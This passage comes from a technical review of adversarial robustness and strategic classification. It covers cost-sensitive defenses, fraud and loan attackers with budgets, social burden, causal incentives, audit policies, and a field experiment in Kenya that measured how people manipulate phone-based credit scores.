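Ehrenberg and colleagues also trained against attackers who want one of the 42 errors that stay within a category. The gain in robustness was smaller, and accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower. An attacker who wants any error would presumably choose mostly among these 42, since they are easy to cause, so leaving out the rest makes the network's task only slightly easier. If so, a defender gains most by ruling out goals that are hard to defend against, and the number of goals matters less.

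Guessing the attacker's goal wrong lowers accuracy. The network trained for changes of category is right only 33.4% of the time against attackers who want any error, 12 points below the adversarially trained network. Ehrenberg and colleagues also tested other cases where the defender assumed the wrong goals, including some where it hedged between several, but hedging never matched adversarial training against the worst goal.

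Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong. By a rough calculation from the table, if attackers alter every image, the network prepared for changes of category is more accurate overall as long as fewer than a third of them want any error. If attackers alter fewer than 30% of images, it is more accurate even when all of them want any error, because it does better on unaltered images. When attacks are that rare, though, an ordinary network may be more accurate than both. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which a defender of traffic-sign software, for example, would not accept.

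### When errors differ in harm

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Xiao Zhang and David Evans use a matrix of the same shape for the defender's losses. Each entry is the potential harm of one error to whoever deploys the model. They train the classifier to resist input changes that would cause harmful errors, regardless of who might want those errors.

A harm matrix is more practical than a matrix of goals because decision makers usually know their own losses better than they know other people's motives. They can ignore a harmless error even if attackers are eager to cause it. However, they can't use a harm matrix to exclude an error that would be disastrous but that nobody would gain from causing, so they spend resources guarding against an attack that may never come.

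Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, combine the two readings. They describe the entries of their matrix as potential harm, but take a zero to mean that attackers have no significant incentive to cause that error. Harm and incentive can differ in their example of cancer diagnosis. Missing a malignant tumor is the worst error for the patient, but a person who wants an insurance payout would gain from having a benign tumor classified as malignant.

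Their contribution is a guarantee, where Ehrenberg and colleagues report accuracy under attack. It builds on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. A small change to the input can alter the frequencies of the labels only slightly. If the correct label is far enough ahead, no change smaller than a certain distance can displace it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_k the frequency of label k, and Ω the set of wrong labels that would do harm. The distance within which no harmful error is possible is then at least

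$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{top}})-\Phi^{-1}\bigl(\max_{k\in\Omega}p_k\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here p_top is the frequency of the most common label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a frequency into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The ordinary guarantee uses the same formula, but Ω includes every wrong label.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of a cat picture "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% of the time, and each kind of vehicle at most 2% of the time. The ordinary guarantee, calculated from the 60% and the 30%, extends to a distance of 0.19. If only vehicle labels would do harm, the guarantee can be calculated from the 60% and the 2% instead, and it extends to 0.58, about three times as far.

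Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee for a limited set of harmful errors covers at least as large a distance as the ordinary guarantee, provided that the most common label isn't harmful. Computing the exact label frequencies would require infinitely many noisy copies, so in practice they estimate the frequencies and use cautious bounds. The benefit from limiting the set of errors, like the 22 points on CIFAR-10, requires no change to the network. They also train networks to extend the guarantee further, and report that overall accuracy stays largely the same.

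### Limiting reach by price

Ehrenberg and colleagues' model has no cost term, so the changes an attacker can make don't depend on how much it stands to gain. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, instead limit the attacker by the price of its changes. They study records such as card payments, where the distance measures used in image research make little sense. For example, a fraudster can find out the price of switching from an Android phone to an iPhone, but there is no clear way to judge whether the switch is a small change to a payment record.

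They model attackers with two kinds of budget. A cost-bounded attacker will spend up to a fixed amount ε on any input. A utility-bounded attacker compares the cost c(x, x′) of turning x into x′ with the gain g(x) from a successful attack, and goes ahead only if the profit is at least τ:

$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$$

An attacker can therefore afford more changes to more valuable inputs. In the card-fraud data, Kireev and colleagues assume that a fraudster can fake the device type for $0.10, register a new email address for $0.20, and buy a different type of payment card for $20, roughly its price on darknet markets. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least $50 can spend up to $10 on a $60 payment, which isn't enough for a new card. On a $200 payment, the same fraudster can spend up to $150, which is more than the $20.30 needed to change all three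 features.

A greedy search finds attacks by changing one feature at a time, each time choosing the change that moves the classifier's score the most per dollar. Against TabNet, a neural network, these attacks cost only about 3% more on average than the cheapest possible ones. But the search may have to run the classifier thousands of times for a single record, which is too slow for training.

For training, Kireev and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker make changes that no real attacker could, such as switching halfway from one type of card to another. They set the costs so that any change within a real attacker's budget is also within the simulated attacker's. The enlarged set is convex, so they can search it with the small gradient steps that Mądry and colleagues use for images. For a utility-bounded attacker, the only other change is to give each record its own budget of g(x)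 − τ, or zero if that is negative.

### Results in dollars

On the card-fraud data, attackers could evade an undefended TabNet classifier with nearly every record they tried, at an average profit of $125. Before training anything, Kireev and colleagues tried the simpler defense of discarding every feature that attackers could change.

| | Twitter bots | Card fraud | Home loans |
|---|---|---|---|
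| Records | 3,400 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Attacker's gain | Number of followers | Size of the payment | Size of the loan |
| Accuracy with all features | 77.5% | 75.5% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy without changeable features | 77.3% | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of guessing | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |

*Three data sets on which Kireev and colleagues tested defenses, with accuracy when nobody attacks. Numbers of records are approximate.*

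For Twitter bots, discarding the features that attackers can change barely reduces accuracy and makes these attacks impossible, so a more elaborate defense was unnecessary. On the loan data, it removes most of the classifier's value, because applicants can change 28 of the 33 features. Discarding features is still a useful benchmark, because a defense that is less accurate than the reduced classifier isn't worth having. Work on images has no such benchmark, since an attacker can change every pixel.

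Training against a fixed budget worked as long as the attacker stayed within it, but attackers who spent much more than the defender expected still made high profits. On the card-fraud data, this training also helped against profit-seeking attackers. But when the defender allowed for a budget of $30, accuracy fell so far that discarding the features was better.

On the loan data, training against a fixed budget did little to stop attackers who wanted profit. With a budget of $4,000, some models even let attackers earn more than an undefended model did. Kireev and colleagues conclude that treating every record as equally important can make a classifier less robust. The small budgets may explain part of this result. Undefended models let attackers make an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000 per loan, while the largest training budget that Kireev and colleagues list for these data is $10,000.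 Someone who expects to gain half a million dollars would rationally spend far more than that, so the defender underestimated how much attackers would spend and also ignored differences between loans.

Training that took the attackers' gain into account did better. It reduced their success rate and profit on both data sets, and also gave some protection against attackers with a fixed budget. In one test on the loan data, the defender trained only against attackers who wanted a profit of at least $1 million, so only loans larger than that received any protection in training. The attackers' success rate still fell by 40%, with no loss of accuracy. Kireev and colleagues recommend this kind of training when the defender doesn't know how attackers set their budgets.

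The results depend on the prices, many of which are rough guesses. Kireev and colleagues assume, for instance, that a fake diploma costs $1,000, that temporarily transferring a car to another owner costs $100, and that declaring an extra dollar of income costs a dollar. They note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. But setting the prices too low overestimates the attacker's reach, which can reduce accuracy.

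Kireev and colleagues also assume that an attack doesn't change how much the attacker can gain. When they dropped this assumption and let fraudsters raise the amount of a payment, training against attacks still helped. But stricter settings no longer gave reliably better protection, and some models trained against only the most profitable attacks held up better than models trained against more attacks. They acknowledge that their defenses rely on strong assumptions about the attacker's objective, costs, budget and gains.

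All three of these data sets have only two classes, so each input has just one wrong label, and the attacker can't choose between errors as in the setting Ehrenberg and colleagues study. Kireev and colleagues suggest applying their framework to traffic signs, where both the choice of error and the cost of an alteration would matter, but they don't test this.

### Recent work on costs

Kireev and colleagues avoid features that depend on one another, so that their attackers can change each one separately. In real records, changing one field can make it contradict another, such as when an applicant's years of employment exceed their age. *CaFA* (2025) develops attacks on neural networks for tabular data. These attacks account for cost and must also satisfy the constraints of a database.

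Researchers still often test fraud detectors with distance limits taken from image research. *FraudBench* (2026) lets an attacker shift every standardized feature by up to 0.1 and scores how well a neural network still separates fraud from legitimate payments, where 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.433 to 0.075 on IEEE-CIS, the source of the card-fraud data that Kireev and colleagues used. It fell from 0.626 to 0.005 on a second data set, but only from 0.683 to 0.598 on a third.

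These figures show that some detectors are fragile, but not whether anyone would profit from breaking them. A shift of 0.1 could be free for one feature but require a new payment card for another. *FraudBench* describes its limit as a first stress test and recommends that future work use budgets based on money, profit and the attacker's costs.

Ehrenberg and colleagues model a defender who is unsure about goals. A defender can also be unsure about costs and prepare for a whole set of them, as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld showed for a single classifier. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) extends the problem to two stages. A firm knows what manipulation costs when it deploys its first classifier, but those costs may change before it deploys the second. The range of possible later costs depends on the firm's own decisions, so it has to consider how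 its choices now will affect that range.

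## Changing what manipulation pays

The defenses described so far all adjust the classifier, and most treat every change of features as an attempt to game it, which Podimata calls the robustness perspective. But many people who respond to a classifier are qualified and only trying to meet a strict standard, and some of their changes are real improvements. Decision makers also have tools besides the classifier, such as checking what people report and penalizing those who lie.

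### What strict rules cost honest people

The school's threshold of 0.7 makes no errors, but applicants who scored between 0.5 and 0.7 pay for this accuracy. They are a fifth of all applicants, all of them are qualified, and on average they spend half the value of admission on raising their scores. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this kind of cost the social burden. They define it as the average, over all qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted:

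$$\mathcal{B}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{z:\,f(z)=\text{accept}}c(x,z)\;\Big|\;y=1\Bigr]$$

The measure includes this cost even if a person would refuse to incur it, so it doesn't depend on people responding optimally. For the school, a threshold t between 0.5 and 1 has a burden of 5(t − 0.5)².

| Threshold | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 15% | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.05 |
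| 0.65 | 5% | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.20 |

*Errors and social burden in the school example, where admission is worth 1.*

Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 removes as many errors as raising it from 0.50 to 0.60, but adds three times as much burden.

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs they call outcome-monotonic. Under these costs, a person can move for free to features that make a good outcome less likely, but moving to features that make it more likely costs more the further the person goes. Every classifier is then equivalent to a threshold on the probability that a person is qualified. Any gain in accuracy over the best non-strategic rule requires a higher threshold, which increases the burden. Committing first, as Hardt and colleagues recommend, gives both the highest accuracy and the highest burden of any threshold worth considering.

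Milli and colleagues think the right threshold will usually lie between these extremes. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may be least able to change their features, but false claims use up scarce supplies. Milli and colleagues also find a reason to prefer a Nash equilibrium, which here means a stable rule. The stable thresholds in their model form a range, and the highest is the one a decision maker would choose by committing first. The school's stable thresholds run from 0.60 to 0.70, and the burden at 0.60 is only a quarter of the burden at 0.70.

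### When manipulation is cheaper for some people

A strict rule can burden some groups more than others, either because their qualified members start with weaker features or because changing features costs them more. If an employer treats grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness, for example, careful applicants who are not native speakers start at a disadvantage. Milli and colleagues show that if two groups have the same features but every change costs one group κ times as much, that group's burden is κ times as large. The difference in burden therefore grows whenever the decision maker raises the threshold.

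They illustrate this with 301,536 real American credit scores and an assumed cost for each point a borrower adds to their score. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher lending threshold widened the gap in burden at every cost they tried.

Unequal costs also make errors unavoidable for the school. Suppose the richer half of its applicants can raise their scores by 0.2, while the poorer half pay twice as much per point and can raise theirs by only 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 classifies the richer half correctly but rejects qualified applicants from the poorer half who started between 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 classifies the poorer half correctly but admits unqualified applicants from the richer half who started between 0.4 and 0.5. Any threshold in between makes some errors of both kinds.

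*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern holds whenever the decision maker must apply one rule to both groups. Any rule worth considering wrongly accepts only members of the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects only members of the group with higher costs. For a defender, this means that the attackers who still get through are those with lower manipulation costs, and the honest people shut out are those with higher ones.

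Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave both groups worse off. In their example, a decision maker who can't offer subsidies sets a threshold of about 0.398, which classifies every member of the disadvantaged group correctly. If it can subsidize that group, its best policy is to cover 44% of their costs and raise the threshold to 0.546. Some qualified members of the group are then rejected, and those who have to raise their scores pay more than before, even with the subsidy. By the paper's cost formula, a candidate who starts at 0.35 would pay 0.47 under the old rule and 0.99 under the new one. The advantaged group also loses, because it faces the higher threshold without a subsidy, and only the decision maker gains. Hu and colleagues note that the decision maker could avoid this result by offering the subsidy without making the rule stricter.

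Nearly identical people can face very different costs. At the school's threshold of 0.7, applicants just above 0.5 spend nearly the whole value of admission, while those just below it spend nothing. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) proves that fixed thresholds generally create such a jump. It proposes drawing the threshold at random from a range, so that a person's expected cost changes gradually with their starting point. If the school drew each applicant's threshold uniformly from between 0.6 and 0.8 and told them what it was, its error rate would rise from zero to 5%.

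### Rewarding effort that the evaluator wants

Social burden is easier to justify if the effort it requires makes people better qualified. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can lead people to improve rather than manipulate. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see these actions, so it must base its decision on features the actions affect.

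Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If only the test counts, the student will cheat. If both count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so the student will study. The student will also study at any other weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

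Now suppose that an hour of study adds only 1 point to each score. A student who spends half an hour cheating and half an hour copying gains 1.5 points on both, so no rule that rewards higher scores can make studying the better choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the student can't raise the scores by shifting effort from the desired actions to others, some weighted sum of the scores will make the desired actions optimal. More complicated rules can't encourage any behavior that a weighted sum can't, as long as higher scores never lower the grade.

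The same reasoning applies to a review site that ranks restaurants. A restaurant can buy good reviews or pay people to register visits, but better food improves both its reviews and its visit count. A ranking that balances the two therefore gives restaurants more reason to cook well than one based on either alone. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to agents who want only to pass a classifier and may not fully understand it.

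### Why improvement requires causal knowledge

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows what each action does. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, argue that the evaluator cannot do without this knowledge. Suppose a software company notices that good engineers contribute more to open-source projects and starts to favor applicants who do. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but manipulation if good engineers simply like to contribute. The company's past data may show the same correlation in both cases.

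Miller and colleagues say that a rule encourages improvement if people's responses to it raise the average true label, and that it encourages gaming otherwise. They prove that finding rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. If applicants in the hiring example can change only their open-source contributions, a rule can encourage improvement only if contributions cause skill. Anyone with a method that finds such a rule whenever one exists could therefore use it to discover the direction of cause between contributions and skill.

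The theorem rules out a general method based on correlations alone. This is less of a problem for a teacher, who already knows that students learn from studying, not from copying. But it affects the work on social burden, because Miller and colleagues prove that constructing outcome-monotonic costs also requires causal knowledge.

Avoiding features that don't cause the outcome isn't always the answer. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the company looks only at the score. Applicants can practice more by an amount a and can also raise the score directly by an amount b, at a total cost of

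$$0.625\,a^2-0.75\,ab+0.625\,b^2$$

The negative middle term means doing both together costs less than doing each separately. Applicants who gain 1 for each point of score will choose a = 0.75 and b = 1.25, so they become more skilled even though the company rewards only the score. If the middle term were positive, they would practice less and become less skilled. A decision maker therefore needs to know both what causes the outcome and what the changes cost.

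If every change of features were a real improvement, the school could go back to its lenient threshold of 0.5. Applicants between 0.3 and 0.5 would then improve to 0.5 and become qualified. A threshold of 0.7 would also produce no errors, but it would admit only 50% of applicants instead of 70%.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) studies a less extreme case, in which a person who adopts new features becomes as likely to be qualified as people who had those features originally. The paper proves that, with a single feature, the most accurate threshold lies between the one that ignores strategic behavior and the one that treats all of it as manipulation. It also shows that the number of examples needed to learn a nearly optimal linear rule grows only in proportion to the number of features. But the paper's assumption is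 a strong causal claim. For the school that counts books, it would mean that parents could buy books and thereby give their child the same prospects as a child whose home already had them.

### When improvement lasts longer than faking

If faking costs less than improving and the decision happens only once, agents who respond optimally will fake. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that repeated decisions can change this even if nobody detects the faking. In its model, people move up or down a series of levels according to their latest test. Their skill carries over to the next test, with some decay, but they have to fake again each time.

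Let c⁺ be the cost of one unit of improvement and c⁻ the cost of one unit of faking. A share γ of any skill lasts until the next round, and agents value the next round β times as much as the present one. A unit of skill gained today saves them from having to acquire γ units tomorrow, so its effective cost is (1 − βγ)c⁺. Huang and colleagues prove that no series of thresholds can encourage improvement if

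$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^{+}>c^{-}$$

If β and γ are both 0.9, the effective cost of improvement is 0.19c⁺. Honest effort may then be worthwhile even if faking costs only a fifth as much per unit.

The thresholds still have to be set correctly. In this model, reaching a higher level also boosts an agent's skill, as when a teacher pays more attention to a student who did well. If the threshold is too low, agents rely on this boost and fake whatever else they need. If it is too high, they either fake or give up. Huang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable series of thresholds can lead agents to any level of skill through honest effort alone. This result doesn't help against attackers who can't improve, such as a spammer selling a fraudulent product, or against attackers whose fakes last as long as real skill.

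### Raising the price of faking with audits

Lenders verify income and tax authorities audit returns, but most models of strategic classification give the decision maker no such power. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds it. The decision maker announces a linear classifier and an audit policy, which sets a probability of detection for each feature that people can fake and a penalty for people who are caught.

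Suppose an applicant's score is g below the threshold. Faking feature j costs cⱼ per unit, and the classifier gives that feature a weight of wⱼ. The probability of detection is pⱼ, and the stakes Δ are the difference in value between acceptance and getting caught. The full price of reaching the threshold by faking feature j is then

$$\frac{g\,c_j}{w_j}+p_j\,\Delta$$

In their example, a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so the stakes are 2. The applicant can fake income for 0.3, fake a report of their assets for 0.2, or honestly earn a credential for 0.6. (Raising income honestly would cost 0.8.)

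| Detection probability | Fake income | Fake assets | Earn the credential | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Fake assets |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fake assets |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Tie |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Earn the credential |

*Cost of reaching the lender's threshold by each route. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti give the figures for 5% and 40%, and the other rows follow from their formula.*

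The applicant fakes the asset report when the probability of detection is 5% but earns the credential when it is 40%, even though the classifier and the costs of changing features are the same. The amount an agent saves by faking, which Ebrahimi and Franceschetti call the gaming rent, is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for the asset report. An audit removes the incentive to fake once the probability of detection times the stakes reaches the gaming rent, so a 20% chance of detection is enough here. Whether people can profitably game a feature therefore depends on both the feature and how well the decision maker checks it.

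The formula assumes that a small fake is as easy to detect as a large one. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that if small fakes are harder to detect, an agent may do better to spread the deception thinly over several features. Announcing the audit policy also matters, because agents who don't know the true rate will respond to the rate they expect.

### Bringing useful features back

Without audits, a lender that relies on self-reported assets encourages false reports, so it has to give this feature less weight or drop it. Dropping it loses information about honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti construct an extreme case with one feature that ranges from 0 to 1. Qualified applicants are all at 1, unqualified applicants are all at 0, and anyone can fake a 1 for less than acceptance is worth. The lender therefore accepts everyone if its threshold is 1 or lower and rejects everyone if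 it is higher. If fewer than half are qualified, its best option is to reject everyone. With an audit that deters faking and never accuses an honest applicant, the lender can set the threshold at 1 and make no errors.

An audit could also remove the social burden in the school example. Suppose the school penalizes applicants it catches inflating their scores by as much as admission is worth, so that the stakes are 2. If it detects half of all inflated scores, the expected loss from being caught equals the value of admission. The school can then return to a threshold of 0.5, because no unqualified applicant gains by inflating a score and no qualified applicant needs to.

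Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the gain from auditing can't exceed the value of the information in the features that people can fake, so the gain is small if those features predict little. It can also be small if a higher threshold would separate the two groups without an audit, although their measure of the gain doesn't include the burden that a higher threshold puts on honest people.

### Why more auditing can be worse

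Audits sometimes accuse honest people. In the simplest version of the model, an audit catches a fake with probability p and wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability αp. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, α is 0.1, and the unqualified can fake their way in for 0.2 but have no honest way to qualify. If the loan is worth 1 and the stakes are 2, deterring them requires a detection probability of 40%.

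Without an audit, the lender accepts everybody and is right half the time. When the detection probability is just below 40%, all the unqualified applicants still fake, and the lender is right 68% of the time. At 40% they stop faking, and accuracy jumps to 98%. Further auditing only produces more false accusations, which reduce accuracy to 95% at a detection probability of 100%. If false accusations are common enough, qualified applicants will stop applying. The best policy in this model is therefore to audit just enough to deter faking.

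Real agents differ in how much they would lose if an audit caught them. If the decision maker has to audit everyone at the same rate, raising that rate deters those with the most to lose first. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that it is often best to stop before deterring everyone, because deterring the people with little to lose costs more than it gains. So some remaining fraud doesn't prove that an audit policy has failed.

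The decision maker also has to choose between frequent detection and severe penalties. In the lender example, a 20% chance of detection with stakes of 2 deters the applicant as well as a 5% chance with stakes of 8. Rare audits are cheaper and accuse fewer honest people, but each false accusation does more harm. If that harm grows with the square of the stakes, moving from the first policy to the second multiplies the harm to each falsely accused person by 16 and divides the number of false accusations by 4, so total harm quadruples. A firm that doesn't bear this harm will prefer the most severe penalty the law allows, while a decision maker who counts it will prefer more detection and milder penalties.

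### Choosing what to audit

A decision maker with many features to check has to divide its inspections among them. This is fairly easy if each agent has only one profitable way to fake. In that case, the decision maker adds inspections wherever they will next deter the most valuable group of agents.

Choosing what to inspect becomes computationally hard when agents have overlapping options and inspections are limited to a fixed number. Suppose a lender receives six kinds of document and can check only three of them often enough to deter faking. Each dishonest applicant can fake either of two kinds, and will switch to the other if the lender checks only one. The lender must therefore choose three kinds that include both options for as many of these applicants as possible. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this is the same as finding the group of k points in a network with the most links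 among them, which is NP-hard.

If the lender can instead buy as many inspections as it wants at a constant price, and cares only about how many fakes it deters, it can provably find the best allocation in polynomial time. An exact solution is also practical when only a few features need checking. These results are theoretical, and the accompanying simulations use artificial populations, so they don't show how well any actual audit policy works.

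### Attackers with nothing to lose

Audits can deter an attack that is still possible. At 40% detection, the loan applicant can still fake the asset report and would succeed more often than not, but faking it isn't worth the risk. Defenses such as adversarial training, by contrast, have to make the classifier work correctly despite the manipulation.

But an attacker who can't earn the credential is harder to deter than an applicant who can. The attacker's only alternative to faking is giving up, so the lender must remove the whole profit of 0.8, not just the saving of 0.4. That requires a detection probability of 40% instead of 20%. If the lender can only reject the people it catches, the loss from being caught falls from 2 to 1, and the required probability rises to 80%.

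If an attacker who is caught loses only the hoped-for gain, and spends a share s of that gain on each attempt, deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 1 − s. For a spammer who spends a thousandth of what a delivered message is worth, that probability is 99.9%. To deter this spammer, an audit would have to block almost every message, as a filter would.

Deterrence therefore depends on knowing who the attacker is and being able to take something from them. A lender usually has a borrower's name and can report a fraud, but a spammer who loses an account may open another. If an attacker uses a stolen identity, the penalty may fall on the victim. A platform could require a deposit or a long account history so that every user has something to lose, but honest newcomers would have to meet the same requirement.

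## Whether manipulation costs and responses can be measured

A lender can choose an audit rate only if it knows how much borrowers save by lying, and a school can choose a threshold of 0.7 only if it knows that applicants can raise their scores by 0.2. In most work on strategic classification, researchers assume such numbers and simulate agents who behave accordingly. Björkegren and colleagues instead measured them by paying people in Kenya to change how they used their phones. They estimated the cost of each change from the responses and tested decision rules built on those estimates. As far as they know, nobody had done this before with real manipulation. The online index EconPapers lists the study in issue 9 of the 2026 *American Economic Review*.

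The researchers modeled the experiment on digital credit, in which a lender's app records how applicants use their phones and turns the record into a credit score. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so they paid participants according to traits an app predicted, such as income.

### Paying for one behavior at a time

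The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organization in Nairobi, to deploy their app to 1,557 adults. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts and battery level. Each Wednesday it offered every participant a new challenge, and the Busara Center paid the earnings a week later.

In control weeks, participants received a fixed sum regardless of how they used their phones, which showed the researchers how each participant normally behaved. In other weeks, the app randomly assigned each participant one behavior and a price for it. For example, one message offered 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. Some prices were negative, so participants lost money each time they engaged in the behavior.

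The model behind the estimates gives person i a natural behavior xᵢ and a matrix of costs Cᵢ. A rule pays α + β′x, where β holds the weight on each behavior, and the cost of moving away from xᵢ grows with the square of the distance. The person therefore chooses

$$x_i^*(\beta)=\arg\max_{x}\Bigl[\alpha+\beta'x-\tfrac12(x-x_i)'C_i(x-x_i)\Bigr]=x_i+C_i^{-1}\beta$$

If changing one behavior doesn't affect the cost of changing another, each behavior shifts by its weight divided by its cost. This matches the β/c in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, but with a separate cost for each behavior and person. Payments rise steadily with x, so there is no threshold for participants to stop just past.

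The formula implies that doubling the price doubles the shift. In the experiment, average responses did rise roughly in a straight line with the price. Penalties seemed to have less effect than rewards, but the experiment included few of them.

| Behavior | Estimated cost | Extra actions per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Sending or receiving a text in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
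| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

*Manipulation costs in cents per squared action, from Björkegren and colleagues. The last column follows from their formula.*

Most of these estimates make sense, since texts are cheap to send and getting a call requires someone else's help. Complicated measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. But one extreme estimate, a cost of 3.1 million for making one's average call a second longer, probably means only that the experiment detected no effect.

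People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Björkegren and colleagues divide each cost by a personal factor γᵢ, which they call gaming ability. They estimate that a person at the 90th percentile of this ability finds manipulation twice as easy as a person at the 10th. Technical skill explains little of the difference, since participants who rated their skills as advanced found manipulation only 9% easier than the rest.

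Paying for one behavior sometimes changed another. When the app paid participants for missed incoming calls, they also sent more texts, perhaps asking friends to call. But about 95% of these side effects were too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the researchers left all of them out of the final model. A professional who looked for behaviors that are easy to change together might find some that this model misses.

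### From costs to a decision rule

The constant term can offset the average effect of manipulation but not the differences in that effect between people. Manipulating a behavior with weight β adds γβ²/c to a person's payment, so doubling the weight quadruples these differences.

The estimator of Björkegren and colleagues takes this into account when it chooses the weights:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i}\frac1B\sum_{b}\Bigl[y_i-\alpha-\beta'\bigl(\hat x_i+\hat C_{ib}^{-1}\beta\bigr)\Bigr]^2+\lambda\sum_k|\beta_k|$$

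Here yᵢ is the payment person i should get, and x̂ᵢ is the person's natural behavior, estimated from control weeks. The matrix Ĉᵢᵦ is one of B random draws of the person's costs. The draws are necessary because the decision maker won't know how good a new applicant is at gaming the rule. The last term, a LASSO penalty, discourages large weights and drops weak features. The researchers set it so that no rule used more than three behaviors, because participants had to read the rules on small screens.

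Removing the term Ĉᵢᵦ⁻¹β gives the standard rule, which assumes people will keep behaving as they did in control weeks. For income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The robust rule paid slightly less for calls, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.107 cents, and replaced the payment for texts received with a deduction for evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

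In simulations based on the Kenyan data, excluding every behavior that people can change easily made rules harder to manipulate, but it also discarded useful information and in some cases increased the error. Average battery level, for instance, was among the best predictors and also easy to change.

Giving less weight to a behavior because it is easy to manipulate is sometimes a mistake. If the people who should get the benefit are also the ones who find manipulation easiest, manipulation helps identify them. Björkegren and colleagues simulate such a case, in which even the standard rule becomes more accurate once people respond to it, and their estimator raises the weight on the manipulated behavior.

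### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it predicted from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. It randomly chose which trait to reward, whether to use a standard or a robust rule, and whether to reveal the rule. When the rule was revealed, participants saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see how different behavior would change their pay. Otherwise, they learned only the trait and the maximum reward.

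The traits included income, intelligence, marital status, technical skill and several measures of sociability or phone use. The researchers converted each trait into a correct payment between $0 and $10, and measured how much the actual payments differed from it.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody manipulates | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual error, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
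| Actual error, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Forecast error, rule disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |

*Errors in payment, pooled over all traits, from Björkegren and colleagues. The measure is root mean squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight.*

With disclosed rules, the robust version had an 11% lower error, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). With hidden rules, the gap was 7 cents, too small to be confident it was real. For income alone, the disclosed robust rule also did better, by 19 cents, but each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations, so this could easily be luck.

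Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule and disclosing it at the same time would increase error by 9.3% relative to the hidden standard rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an early version of the study, put this increase at about 8%. Disclosing the robust rule increased its own error by 11%.

A check in the study's appendix makes the cost of disclosure less certain. Some participants had already earned money for changing the behaviors that a rule used, so they may have been better at it than a new applicant would be. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. When the rules were disclosed, robust rules still had a smaller error than standard rules ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard rules had a larger error when hidden ($5.12) than when disclosed. The $5.12 figure has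 a wide margin of error, so it doesn't show that disclosure helps. The study therefore supports robust rules more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of the cost of disclosure.

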